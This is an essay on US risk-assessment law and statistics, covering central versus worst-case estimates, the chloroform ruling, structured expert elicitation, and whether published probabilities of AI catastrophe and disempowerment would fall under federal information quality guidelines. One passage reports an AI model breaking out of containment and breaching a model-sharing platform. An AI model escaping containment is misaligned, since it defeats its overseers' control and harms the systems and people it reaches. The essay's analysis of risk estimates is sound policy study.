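An upper limit guards against underestimating a risk, but it does not show how large the risk probably is. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the federal government complained in its 1990 Regulatory Program that "reasonable worst-case" assumptions could overstate the expected risk by several orders of magnitude and that they directed scarce resources toward trivial risks.

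Part of the overstatement comes from multiplying cautious assumptions. Belzer, a former OMB economist writing for a market-oriented research center, compared some standard assumptions with averages from EPA's own handbook. Assessors traditionally assumed that a 70 kg adult drinks 2 liters of tap water a day. The average adult weighs more and drinks about 1 liter, so the assumption roughly doubles the dose per kilogram. Many assessments also assume 70 years at one address, although the average stay is 12 years. If only that address has contaminated water, the two assumptions together overstate the average resident's lifetime dose about twelvefold. Using an upper limit for the chemical's potency overstates the risk further.

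Some risk estimates are more cautious than others, which makes it hard for regulators to compare risks. If every estimate were twelve times too high, they could still compare them. The table shows three invented hazards, with lognormal uncertainty about how many deaths each causes in a year.

| Hazard | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, well studied | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| B, less well studied | 3 | 8 | 30 |
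| C, poorly studied | 0.3 | 15 | 30 |

An agency that publishes only the 95th percentile would tackle B before A, even though A probably kills more people and its mean is nearly twice B's. It would also treat B and C as equal. This is the strongest practical reason for adding a central estimate, because comparing upper bounds partly measures how little scientists know about each hazard.

The table also shows that "add a central estimate" is incomplete advice unless it specifies the median or the mean. C is by far the least important hazard by the median, but as serious as A by the mean. Critics of worst-case assumptions tend to expect an honest central figure to make a risk look smaller. That is true of B, and of C if the agency reports the median, but the mean leaves C at the top of the list.

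Some scientists defended cautious estimates. An appendix to the National Research Council's 1994 report argued that uncertainty makes some error inevitable, and that society may choose to err by spending too much money rather than by saving too few lives. On this view, a cautious estimate only tilts close decisions toward safety and does not fix the value of a life.

This is a reasonable argument for strict limits, but a weaker one for publishing the upper bound alone, because officials can act on it after reading both a mean and an upper bound. The 1994 report itself warned that managers might be "operating in the dark" about how cautious a figure was if nobody had calculated the uncertainty. They might add a safety margin without knowing that the estimate already contained a large one.

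The same report also gave a reason not to rely on a central estimate alone. Estimates of the potency of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had differed by a factor of 10 billion, though only because some analysts included biologically implausible models. When the range is that wide, the Council wrote, the best estimate matters less than the chance that the true risk is high enough to change the decision. An official might reasonably act on a small probability that the risk is as large as 1 in 100.

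### Definitions that Congress considered

The Congress that passed the 1996 drinking water amendments had already seen attempts to define a central figure. The House Committee on Commerce's *Job Creation and Wage Enhancement Act of 1995* (1995) would have required several agencies to give a "best estimate" of risk, based on one of three things:

- central estimates that use the most plausible assumptions;
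- a combination of estimates from different scenarios, weighted by their probabilities;
- any other method designed to give "the most unbiased representation of the most plausible level of risk".

The whole definition in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy Risk Management Act of 1995* (1995) uses nearly the same words as the third option. The phrase combines two statistics. An "unbiased" estimate is right on average, which suggests the mean, while the "most plausible level" is the mode. For the town with the solvent, the mean is 4.4 and the mode is 1.

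The House bill also sensibly allowed an agency to present several best estimates instead of one in cases like arsenic, where several models were equally plausible. The 1996 law does not mention this option, although an agency could probably justify it under "to the extent practicable".

### OMB's definition and the committee's reply

OMB's draft bulletin of 2006 had a definition that closely resembled the House bill's, though its footnote cited two textbooks. A central estimate could be:

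- the mean of the distribution;
- a figure combining estimates based on different assumptions, "weighted by their relative plausibility";
- "any estimate judged to be most representative of the distribution".

The Office of Management and Budget added that the figure should "neither understate nor overstate the risk" and should give the public the expected risk. In a later passage, it said it used "central" and "expected" to mean the same thing.

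These statements are consistent only if the distribution is roughly symmetrical. The first option is the expected risk by definition, and so is the second if the weights are probabilities and each estimate is itself a mean. The third would let an agency choose the median as the most representative estimate. If the risk is lognormal and its 95th percentile is 100 times the median, that choice would comply with the definition but understate the expected risk by a factor of 50.

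Elsewhere, the draft had a better answer, asking agencies, where appropriate, to describe the uncertainty in an influential assessment fully enough to make the mean, median, mode and percentiles apparent. Readers with all of these would not need to guess what "central" meant. The draft also discouraged agencies from highlighting only high or only low estimates.

The committee that reviewed the draft agreed that a single figure could mislead, but it rejected OMB's definition. *Standards for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2007 review, calls it "misleading" to treat "central" and "expected" as synonyms. The expected value is the mean, but a central estimate could be an arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean, a median, or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values. The committee also cautioned against averaging fundamentally different predictions, a caution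 that matters most when experts disagree about the basic model.

The committee then asked what the estimate was meant to be central to, since a distribution can describe uncertainty, variability or both. An analyst might put the average exposure into a model and call the result a central estimate of risk. The committee accepted this for a symmetrical distribution of exposures with a single peak, but warned that it could be unreasonable for a skewed one.

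For example, suppose a chemical is harmful only above 10 units a day. In a town of 1,000, 900 people consume 1 unit a day and the other 100, who drink from old wells, consume 31. The average is 4 units, so a model using that average would predict no harm, even though 100 people are above the harmful level. To get the average risk, the analyst has to calculate each group's risk and then average across all 1,000 people.

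The committee's most important objection was that relying on an average may not protect the people public health agencies often aim to protect, such as children, the elderly, the sick or the developing fetus. A central estimate helps protect them only if it is the average for the vulnerable group. In the town with the solvent, a limit that looked acceptable for the average resident might not be acceptable for the slow metabolizers, whose risk is five times as high.

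Paragraph B is less open to this objection than OMB's definition was, because it requires a central estimate "for the specific populations" that the agency has assessed. But the requirement does not help groups whose risk EPA has not estimated separately, such as people especially susceptible to arsenic.

The committee also doubted that every assessment needs a central estimate. NASA sets limits for chemicals in spacecraft at levels it considers protective and explains the uncertainties, but reports no central estimate or range. The engineers who design the air and water systems had asked for a single target number. A safety limit can therefore be presented without a central estimate, but predicting how many astronauts would fall ill would still require one.

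EPA told the committee that it found "central estimate" and "expected risk" "quite different" and did not use them interchangeably. By "central estimate" it usually meant the result of a particular model, such as a maximum likelihood estimate. "Expected risk" usually involved judgements about whom EPA expected to be exposed, such as the average consumer or the most exposed 5%, so an expected risk in this sense need not be a mean.

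The 1996 law's requirements depend on whether the two terms are synonyms. If they are, as OMB thought, the "or" in Paragraph B introduces a second name for the mean, and an agency that reports a median has not complied. If they differ, the agency may choose which to report. The second reading is more natural, since lawyers generally assume that Congress uses different words for different things, and the committee's account of the statistics supports it. But it lets an agency pick the permitted figure that makes a risk look larger or smaller without explaining the choice.

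The committee proposed replacing words such as "central" and "expected" with precise terms. For the solvent, EPA could report the mean and the median, label each one, and explain why they differ.

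## Best available science and the use of expert judgement

Paragraph A governs the evidence from which an agency calculates a mean or a median. Because "best available" sets no minimum level of certainty, EPA may have to act on a doubtful finding if it has nothing better. The leading court decision on the duty to use the best available science concerns chloroform, a trihalomethane that forms in chlorinated water.

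### What EPA found about chloroform, and what it did

In 1994 EPA proposed a health goal of zero for chloroform, which had caused tumors in rodents. It had no data pointing to a safe dose, so by policy it assumed that risk was proportional to dose, all the way down to zero, as it later did for arsenic. EPA accepted that it could set a goal above zero for a carcinogen if the evidence showed a safe threshold.

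By March 1998, an expert panel convened under EPA's auspices had concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer in people above a certain range of doses but probably does not below it, according to *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), a ruling reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter. The panel's work was independently peer reviewed. EPA agreed with the conclusion, while conceding that nobody knew the precise mechanism. Chloroform appeared to kill cells, with tumors arising as the tissue grew back, rather than act directly on DNA, so a dose too small to kill cells should not cause cancer.

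EPA calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion (ppb) from the cancer data, with a 1,000-fold safety margin. It then proposed 300 ppb, because lower doses can still harm the liver. But its final rule of December 1998 set the goal at zero, while calling the science behind the threshold "well founded". EPA said it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board, a group of outside scientists, before giving up a long-held policy. It could not finish doing so by the Act's deadline of November 1998.

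The goal is not enforceable, but companies that clean up polluted land may have to meet drinking water goals there. At the Stringfellow waste site, EPA had set a cleanup level of 6 ppb for chloroform on the assumption that any dose carries some risk, although the tap water limit for all trihalomethanes together was 100 ppb. The court accepted that a goal of zero would probably raise the chemical industry's costs, so the industry could sue.

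### Why the court set the goal aside

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against EPA on 31 March 2000 and rejected all five of the agency's defenses. EPA had accepted the finding of a threshold and then acted against it, so the judges did not have to choose between competing scientific views.

| EPA's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| A goal above zero would be a major change. | Only the result would change. EPA would be applying its existing rules to new evidence. |
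| EPA had not finished consulting its advisory board. | EPA could revise its conclusion later but had to follow its own findings in the meantime. |
| The right goal might be 70 ppb, not 300. | That could justify choosing 70, but not zero. |
| The goal had no practical effect. | It affected cleanup costs, and a lack of effect would not excuse ignoring the science anyway. |
| The 1998 findings were not final, and the zero goal was only interim. | All scientific conclusions are open to some doubt, and the Act covers interim actions too. |

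EPA had assumed that people get 80% of their chloroform from drinking water, but it was considering a figure of 20%, which would have cut the goal from 300 ppb to about 70 ppb. The court thought uncertainty about this share might support the lowest goal between 70 and 300 ppb, but not one outside that range. EPA may therefore choose a cautious figure under Paragraph A if the evidence supports it.

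The court also settled what "available" means. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that the word would be senseless if it meant "expected to be available at some future date".

The advisory board's draft report came out on the day of the hearing and supported a threshold. EPA then stopped defending its decision, but the court ruled anyway, partly because EPA had not promised to adopt a goal above zero. The court struck down the zero goal without choosing a replacement. EPA removed the zero goal from the regulations and adopted a goal of 70 ppb in 2006.

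### How far the ruling reaches

EPA lost because it had published a finding and then ignored it. If it had said that the evidence was too weak to abandon the straight-line assumption, the industry would have had to persuade the judges that EPA had misread the science. Courts usually defer to agencies on such questions. In *City of Waukesha v. EPA* (2003), water utilities and trade associations argued that EPA had not used the best available science to set limits for radium, uranium and other radioactive substances. The D.C. Circuit held that it had.

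The same reasoning can count against an agency that delays regulating. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, quoted the D.C. Circuit's *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Envt'l Protection Agency* (2000) in a case about chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that EPA had declined to ban while it studied the evidence further. The court wrote that EPA could not refuse to act merely because later evidence might contradict what it knew. It thus applied the test from the chloroform case, which concerned a rule stricter than the evidence supported, to a refusal to regulate. But the chlorpyrifos case arose under food safety law, and the Ninth Circuit later reheard it with more judges, so the 2018 opinion is not binding precedent.

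EPA took a similar view of timing in its 2002 information quality guidelines, where it said that "best available" usually means available when it makes the assessment. When a new study appeared, EPA would compare the cost and delay of adding it with how much it might improve the result. EPA did not promise to reopen an assessment for every new study.

### Weight of evidence

The chloroform panel's work had been peer reviewed, but much of the evidence EPA uses has not been. Under its weight-of-evidence approach, EPA still considers unreviewed studies but generally gives them less weight. Its staff judge the quality and limitations of each kind of evidence and explain how the different kinds relate to one another.

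Suppose EPA has three sources on a solvent. A peer-reviewed study of 200 factory workers found more cancers than expected. An unreviewed company study, which followed EPA's rules for laboratory tests, found no tumors in 400 rats. Local doctors have reported a cluster of cancer cases near the factory. The staff would examine each source, since counting two against one would be a poor way to decide. They would ask whether the workers had also handled another carcinogen, whether rats process the solvent as people do, and whether the doctors' patients had drunk the local water.

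EPA's guidelines rank a strong reviewed study above a weak unreviewed one, but they give no formula for weighing a large, careful company study against a small published one that conflicts with it. Information that has undergone formal outside peer review is presumed to be objective, though a critic can rebut that presumption. OMB's 2004 peer review bulletin requires agencies to have influential scientific information reviewed before release. The bulletin made unreviewed assessments rarer, but assessments can still include unreviewed data.

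### When expert judgement counts as data

The staff weighing those three studies would be using their judgement to interpret measurements. Sometimes experts have to estimate the number itself. For example, an agency may need to know how often the building around a reactor would contain the radiation if the core melted. It can't melt reactor cores to find out, so it has to ask engineers for an estimate.

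Paragraph A allows "data" from accepted or best available methods, but the Act leaves open whether an engineer's estimate counts as data. The Department of Labor listed expert testimony as acceptable evidence. EPA, however, asked for flexibility in assessing chemical accidents, which suggests it had some doubt that expert judgement met the ordinary requirement.

The National Academies committee that reviewed OMB's draft risk bulletin in 2007 offers the best guide to whether the methods are "accepted". It sorted techniques for analyzing uncertainty into three levels. The first contains methods that nearly all scientists accept, including the use of probability to express a person's degree of belief. Methods for obtaining those probabilities from experts are in the second level, which contains techniques that analysts use but have not standardized. These techniques have passed peer review,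 but specialists disagree about when to use each one. The third level contains methods still in development. The committee advised against requiring a particular method where practice was not yet standardized.

Expert judgement is hard to defend as an "accepted" method if that means one on which scientists generally agree. It is easier to defend as the best available method when nobody can measure the quantity. This distinction could matter at FDA and CDC, whose guidelines mention only accepted methods. The statute also allows best available methods, but only if they are reliable enough for the decision.

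The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, issued in November 2024, recommends formally consulting experts when data are sparse, when specialists disagree about whether the data apply, or when several models fit what they know. An agency that can collect data should do that instead, and should not turn to experts just to save money.

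The NRC also warns that asking experts does not create new knowledge. The aim is to show the range of experts' views and how common each view is. Their answers are direct evidence of what they believe but only indirect evidence of the risk, and can be no better than the evidence they have seen.

### How a structured elicitation works

A structured expert elicitation is a series of interviews, conducted by a set procedure, that turns specialists' knowledge into probabilities. The NRC divides the work into ten steps, with outside reviewers following it from the start. Most elicitations include some version of these six:

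1. **Selecting experts.** The organizers look for people who know the evidence, hold a range of views and have no conflict of interest. They may ask scientists to nominate one another, so that an agency cannot pick only people who agree with it.
2. **Defining the quantity.** Someone who knew everything should be able to answer the question without asking what it meant. "How dangerous is the solvent?" fails this test. "How many extra cancers per 1,000 people would 70 years of drinking this town's water cause?" comes much closer.
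3. **Training.** The organizers warn the experts that people tend to be overconfident, to rely on the studies they remember best, and to stay too close to the first number they think of. The experts may practice on almanac questions, such as the height of a mountain.
4. **Eliciting percentiles.** An interviewer asks each expert for several points on a distribution, often the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The interviewer also asks what evidence would support a different answer.
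5. **Checking calibration.** The organizers ask related questions to which they know the answers or soon will. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 ranges should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the expert is overconfident.
6. **Combining the answers.** The organizers may average the experts' distributions, ask the group to agree on one, or leave them separate.

The fifth step affects the sixth, because organizers can give more weight to experts who did well on the test questions. Suppose one expert puts the chance that the solvent is harmless at 80% and another puts it at 20%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 50%. If the first expert gets three-quarters of the weight because of better test results, it rises to 65%.

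Specialists disagree about whether such weights are worth the effort. In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) compared several schemes using data from past elicitations and concluded that weights based on social networks were no substitute for weights based on test performance. Suitable test questions are hard to find, though, and many elicitations use equal weights or none.

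An ordinary questionnaire, including most surveys of AI experts, omits several of these steps.

### Reactor accidents: one pooled answer for each question

The NRC had good reason to be careful with expert judgement. Its first major study of reactor accidents, in 1975, drew so much criticism that four years later the commission said it did not regard the study's overall risk figures as reliable. Its next major study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, estimated the risks of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the study used a new process for eliciting expert judgement, developed in response to criticism of earlier work.

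The analysts used operating records where they could, for example to estimate how often pumps fail. They needed experts for questions on which there was little or no record, such as how much hydrogen a damaged core would produce or how much pressure a containment building could withstand. The NRC set up seven panels of 3 to 10 people from the nuclear industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.

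After the first meeting, panel members had one to four months to prepare their own analyses, which could include new computer calculations. They then met to discuss their methods but not their numbers, because people may unconsciously change an estimate to fit in with a group. In most cases, each expert gave their estimates in a private interview.

The project staff averaged the experts' answers to each question with equal weights, because many studies had found that this simple method performed best. They fed the averaged distributions into models of the plants, along with distributions for pump failures and other events. In one set of results the NRC used as an illustration, the mean frequency of core damage from internal causes, such as pipe breaks and loss of power, was 4.1 in 100,000 per year.

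A pooled distribution does not show how far the experts differed. If one engineer thinks a building has a 95% chance of failing and another says 5%, their average is 50%, the same as if both were unsure and said 50%. For at least one panel, on events inside the reactor vessel, the NRC published each expert's answers and reasoning in a supporting volume alongside the pooled result, so readers can tell disagreement from shared uncertainty.

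The NRC warned that, besides the usual sensitivity of means to a few high values, chance variation in the computer sampling could change a mean by about a factor of two. The analysts therefore sometimes relied on medians or whole distributions instead. The NRC also advised caution about any estimated risk of 1 in 10 million per year or less, because events the study left out might matter more than those it counted.

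### Fine particles: twelve answers shown separately

EPA consulted experts about the risk from fine particles, for which it had far more data. Fine particles are specks of soot, dust and other material small enough to reach deep into the lungs. In EPA's main analyses of the Clean Air Act, avoided deaths made up 85% to 95% of the benefits it could express in money. The estimated benefits therefore depended mostly on how many deaths a given cut in pollution would prevent.

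Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes interviews the consulting firm conducted for EPA. The firm asked 32 of the most published researchers in the field to nominate experts, and 25 replied. Most of the first nine selected were epidemiologists, so the firm added three people from a list supplied by a research institute. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one medical specialist.

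The project team spent 16 months on the interview script. Its main question was how much annual adult deaths in the United States would change if the average level of fine particles fell permanently by 1 microgram per cubic meter. Each interview took about eight hours. The experts could see their answers as graphs and as numbers of deaths, and adjust them until the figures matched what they believed.

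The experts' median estimates ranged from a 0.7% to a 1.6% reduction in deaths, a factor of 2.3. With 2.4 million deaths a year, roughly the American total at the time, that range equals about 17,000 to 38,000 deaths avoided each year.

The experts differed more about whether fine particles cause these deaths at all. Ten of the 12 put the probability at 90% or higher, but the other two said 70% and 35%. Five experts included this doubt in their estimates of the effect. The other seven, including the two most doubtful, estimated the effect assuming it was real and stated the probability separately, so the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable.

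The table shows what happens when an analyst combines the two parts of such an answer, assuming that any real effect reduces deaths.

| Probability that the effect is real | Overall mean, as a share of the expert's original mean | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49th percentile of the original estimate |
| 95% | 95% | 47th percentile |
| 70% | 70% | 29th percentile |
| 35% | 35% | zero |

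The median for the most doubtful expert is zero but the mean is not, as with a chemical that is probably harmless. An agency summarizing this expert's view would therefore have to say which statistic it was using.

The agreement among the other ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts relied on the same few long-term studies and their judgements were therefore not independent. The panel included Arden Pope and Douglas Dockery, who led the two studies that Industrial Economics used for comparison. The experts did allow for uncertainty beyond the studies' statistical margins of error, however, and almost all of them gave wider ranges than the most influential studies had reported.

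Industrial Economics did not test the experts' calibration because it doubted that it could write questions equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists. That is understandable, but without a test, nobody knows whether the experts' 90% ranges would contain the truth 90% of the time.

The firm also decided not to pool the answers, although it had done so with equal weights in a pilot study of five experts. Reviewers of the pilot had disagreed about pooling, and one warned that the combined result might be one no expert would endorse. The firm's best argument was that it had chosen the panel to cover the full range of respected opinion, not to represent researchers proportionally. If only 1% of researchers held a certain view and one of them was on the panel, equal weights would give that view more than 8% of the weight.

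Showing each expert's answer separately preserves the disagreement but leaves the reader to work out a central estimate. One reviewer suggested calculating a regulation's benefits from each expert's answer before pooling the results. The choice might not have mattered much here, because Industrial Economics found that no single expert could shift a pooled distribution by more than 8%.

Six outside reviewers commented on a draft of the study (Mansfield and Patil 2006, *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*). EPA said it would use the findings only to describe the uncertainty in its estimates of benefits. There is a good case that the interviews were the best available method for that purpose, because the published margins of error left out much of what the experts were unsure about. The case would be weaker if EPA had used the same untested judgements to decide how much pollution to allow.

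## Which estimates of AI catastrophe the principles would cover

The information quality guidelines applied to the interviews about fine particles because EPA commissioned them and planned to use the answers in its own analyses. Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from company leaders, academics and forecasters, who have no duties under the guidelines. The SDWA principles apply to such a figure only if a federal agency's influential analysis of risks to health, safety or the environment relies on it or presents it as the agency's own.

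### When an outsider's figure becomes an agency's

The OMB guidelines apply to "information" that an agency "disseminates", and both definitions have exceptions. Information does not include links to other people's web pages, or opinions if "the agency's presentation makes it clear" that it is offering someone's opinion and not a fact or its own view.

Under the guidelines, dissemination means distribution to the public that an agency initiates or sponsors. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained that an agency sponsors the release of a study if it directs the researchers to publish, or if it has the authority to review and approve the results beforehand. The guidelines do not cover a study that an agency only funds through a grant, leaving the researchers to decide whether and what to publish. OMB advised those researchers to add a disclaimer that the views are their own.

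The guidelines also apply to outside work if an agency presents it in a way that reasonably suggests the agency agrees with it.

### Three cases

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). No agency is involved when he says this in an interview. If an agency quoted the figure in a report and attributed it to him, the opinion exclusion would apply.

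The exclusion would not cover an agency that used his 10% to calculate the benefits of a rule. The total would be the agency's own claim, even if a footnote credited him with the 10%. The agency would also have to make up a number of deaths and a date, because his phrase gives neither. It would have trouble defending the figure as the best available science. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, said that anyone who gives such probabilities is making "a wild guess" (Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)).

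AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer to one version of the question was 5%. The guidelines do not cover such a survey when its authors control its publication, even if a federal grant paid for it.

If an agency then cites the survey to support a rule, the guidelines apply. In June 2002, Graham told agencies that if they were likely to use influential information, they must say so in their own guidelines. He pointed to EPA's draft, which covered any later distribution in which EPA "adopts, endorses or uses" outside information to support a regulation, guidance or another decision. The Department of Transportation's draft extended this to material that members of the public submit. An advocacy group could therefore bring the survey under the guidelines by submitting it as a comment,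 but only if the agency relied on it.

The agency would easily pass OMB's reproducibility test for influential results, which requires that another analyst using the same data and methods be able to get a similar answer. Anyone with the survey data can recompute the researchers' median answer of 5%, but doing so doesn't show that the risk is 5%. An agency that only reports that median, and bases nothing on it, could still argue that it is passing on opinions. Once it treats 5% as the risk, it has made a risk estimate and must give readers the five disclosures.

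OMB's clause covers risks to "human health, safety and the environment", while the survey asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Extinction is a risk to health and safety, but it is arguable whether disempowerment is, because people who lost control of their future to machines might stay healthy. The 5% figure does not separate the risk of one outcome from the risk of the other.

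The principles would not cover some official estimates. OMB exempts press releases, and some agencies drafted a similar exemption for testimony to Congress. Graham wanted both exemptions limited to information that the agency had already released in another form, so that officials could not use them to avoid the standards. Sharing an estimate within the government does not count as dissemination, so an unpublished probability could influence a decision without any of the five disclosures.

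### What the federal government has published

Congress asked for probabilities of this kind in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report expert estimates of the cumulative risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, with likelihood stated separately from consequences. The report must also estimate the likelihood of each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible", and describe the uncertainties. That qualifier works much like "to the extent practicable" in the drinking water law, and it applies to individual threats but not to the cumulative estimate.

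The Department of Homeland Security commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from RAND, a research organization that runs a federally funded center for the department. The assessment covers AI and five other threats. It gives no probability or range of its own for an AI-enabled catastrophe and calls the likelihood "deeply uncertain", a term for cases in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities.

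The assessment gave numbers for other threats. It estimated that a volcanic supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years and that an asteroid 3 kilometers wide hits Earth about once every 10 million years. It also reported that existing estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. The evidence is sparse for many of these threats, and AI in particular is entirely new, so they expected even structured interviews with experts to fall short. They also thought the six threats arose from such different processes that comparing their probabilities would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

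The second is a good reason not to rank the six threats on a single scale, but it does not rule out giving a range for each. The first reason is harder to answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends consulting experts when data are sparse, but its engineers understood concrete and steam pressure, whereas nobody has studied an AI system far more capable than people. RAND could still have published a range and said it had little confidence in it.

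Instead, the assessment repeated estimates from other studies. In surveys of 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and 559 in 2022, the median probability that advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5% each time. A similar survey of 296 people in 2019 had a median of 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Willis and colleagues described the surveys as researchers' opinions.

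Their own verbal judgements were more definite. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity in the next 30 years, and said the likelihood over a longer period, such as 100 years, was unknowable. Many readers will take "no compelling evidence" to mean "unlikely", although the assessment warns elsewhere that low confidence is not the same as low probability. The phrase could be consistent with a probability of one in a thousand or one in ten.

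The judgement is also two years old. Willis and colleagues described scenarios of catastrophe from a highly capable AI as "thought exercises" rather than empirical concerns. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach was far from a global catastrophe, but RAND did not have this kind of evidence.

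It is unclear whether the OMB guidelines cover the RAND assessment. The assessment carries a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily reflect the Department of Homeland Security's official views, which is close to what OMB recommended for independent researchers. But the department requested the work, and if it had the authority to approve the text before release, it sponsored the release. The argument for coverage would be strongest if the department adopted the assessment as its own report under the 2022 Act. Even then, the survey medians could count as clearly labelled opinions, while "no compelling evidence" would be the department's finding.

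The Act does not require another report until ten years after the first, which was due in December 2023. Meanwhile, on 12 June 2026, the government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Officials can base such a decision on a judgement about danger without an agency publishing a probability.

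### The earlier surveys and the tournament

An agency that wanted to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe would have to start with surveys and forecasts from outside government. The 2023 AI Impacts survey surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. One question asked about extinction or disempowerment and set no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

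The Forecasting Research Institute took a slower approach in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, worked in teams, and wrote down their reasons. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the results on AI.

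Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute also scored people on how well they predicted one another's answers. The best scorers tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the experts. But the top fifth was only five people, and people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers may not be good at predicting what AI will do.

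The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a study that brought together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were concerned about it. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The institute found moderate evidence that the two sides' continued disagreement was not due to too little engagement or to misunderstanding each other, so an agency could not count on a longer meeting to produce a consensus.

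### The results of 2025 and 2026

Two newer studies used very different definitions of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organizations took no extra precautions. For five, they put the chance above 10% even with practical precautions.

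The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. It kept the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but asked for separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

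A third figure comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the site's mean probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

The table gives the longest horizon for which each group answered.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer | Published as |
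|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% | research paper |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | median 2.13% | online post, with outside reviewers |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | the same | 2100 | median 12% | the same |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | median 0.38% | the same |
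| 29 AI experts, 2022 | the same | 2100 | median 3% | the same |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on that scale, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | mean 21.5% | research report |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | extinction or near-extinction from AI | 2100 | about 3% | live website |
| Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | online post |

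The last column matters because OMB's presumption of objectivity is for peer-reviewed work, and an online post does not qualify just because its publisher is reputable. OMB thought that even a journal's review was not always enough for influential information. Reviewers can check whether a survey's sampling was fair and its counts were correct, but not whether the respondents were right about the risk of AI catastrophe.

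*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the newest study to use the AI Impacts question, collected answers from 241 models made by 33 developers. The 10% figure is twice the researchers' median, but it is weak evidence about the risk because the models were trained on text in which people had already argued about it. It is also unclear whether the opinion exclusion covers the models' answers, since the exclusion refers to "someone's opinion" and a language model may not count as someone.

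### How the outcome and the wording move the answers

The experts of late 2025 were given a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the others in the table, so their estimate of more than a 20% chance within five years does not necessarily mean that they were far more alarmed. One million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of 10% of the world's population, and a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough without any deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that some experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it was easier to quantify, and that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk above or below 10%.

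News coverage can obscure these distinctions. Axios introduced the study by writing of a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". Readers would not guess from this that a very expensive computer failure could also qualify. The percentages for different risks also cannot be added together, because the categories overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count both as a dangerous capability and as misuse of AI to make weapons.

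The institute's 2026 panel shows the same effect within one group. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For an event that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, the medians were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. An agency that wrote "experts see a 62% chance of a major AI disaster" would be reporting a real result for the smaller event, which is not an estimate of the risk to human survival.

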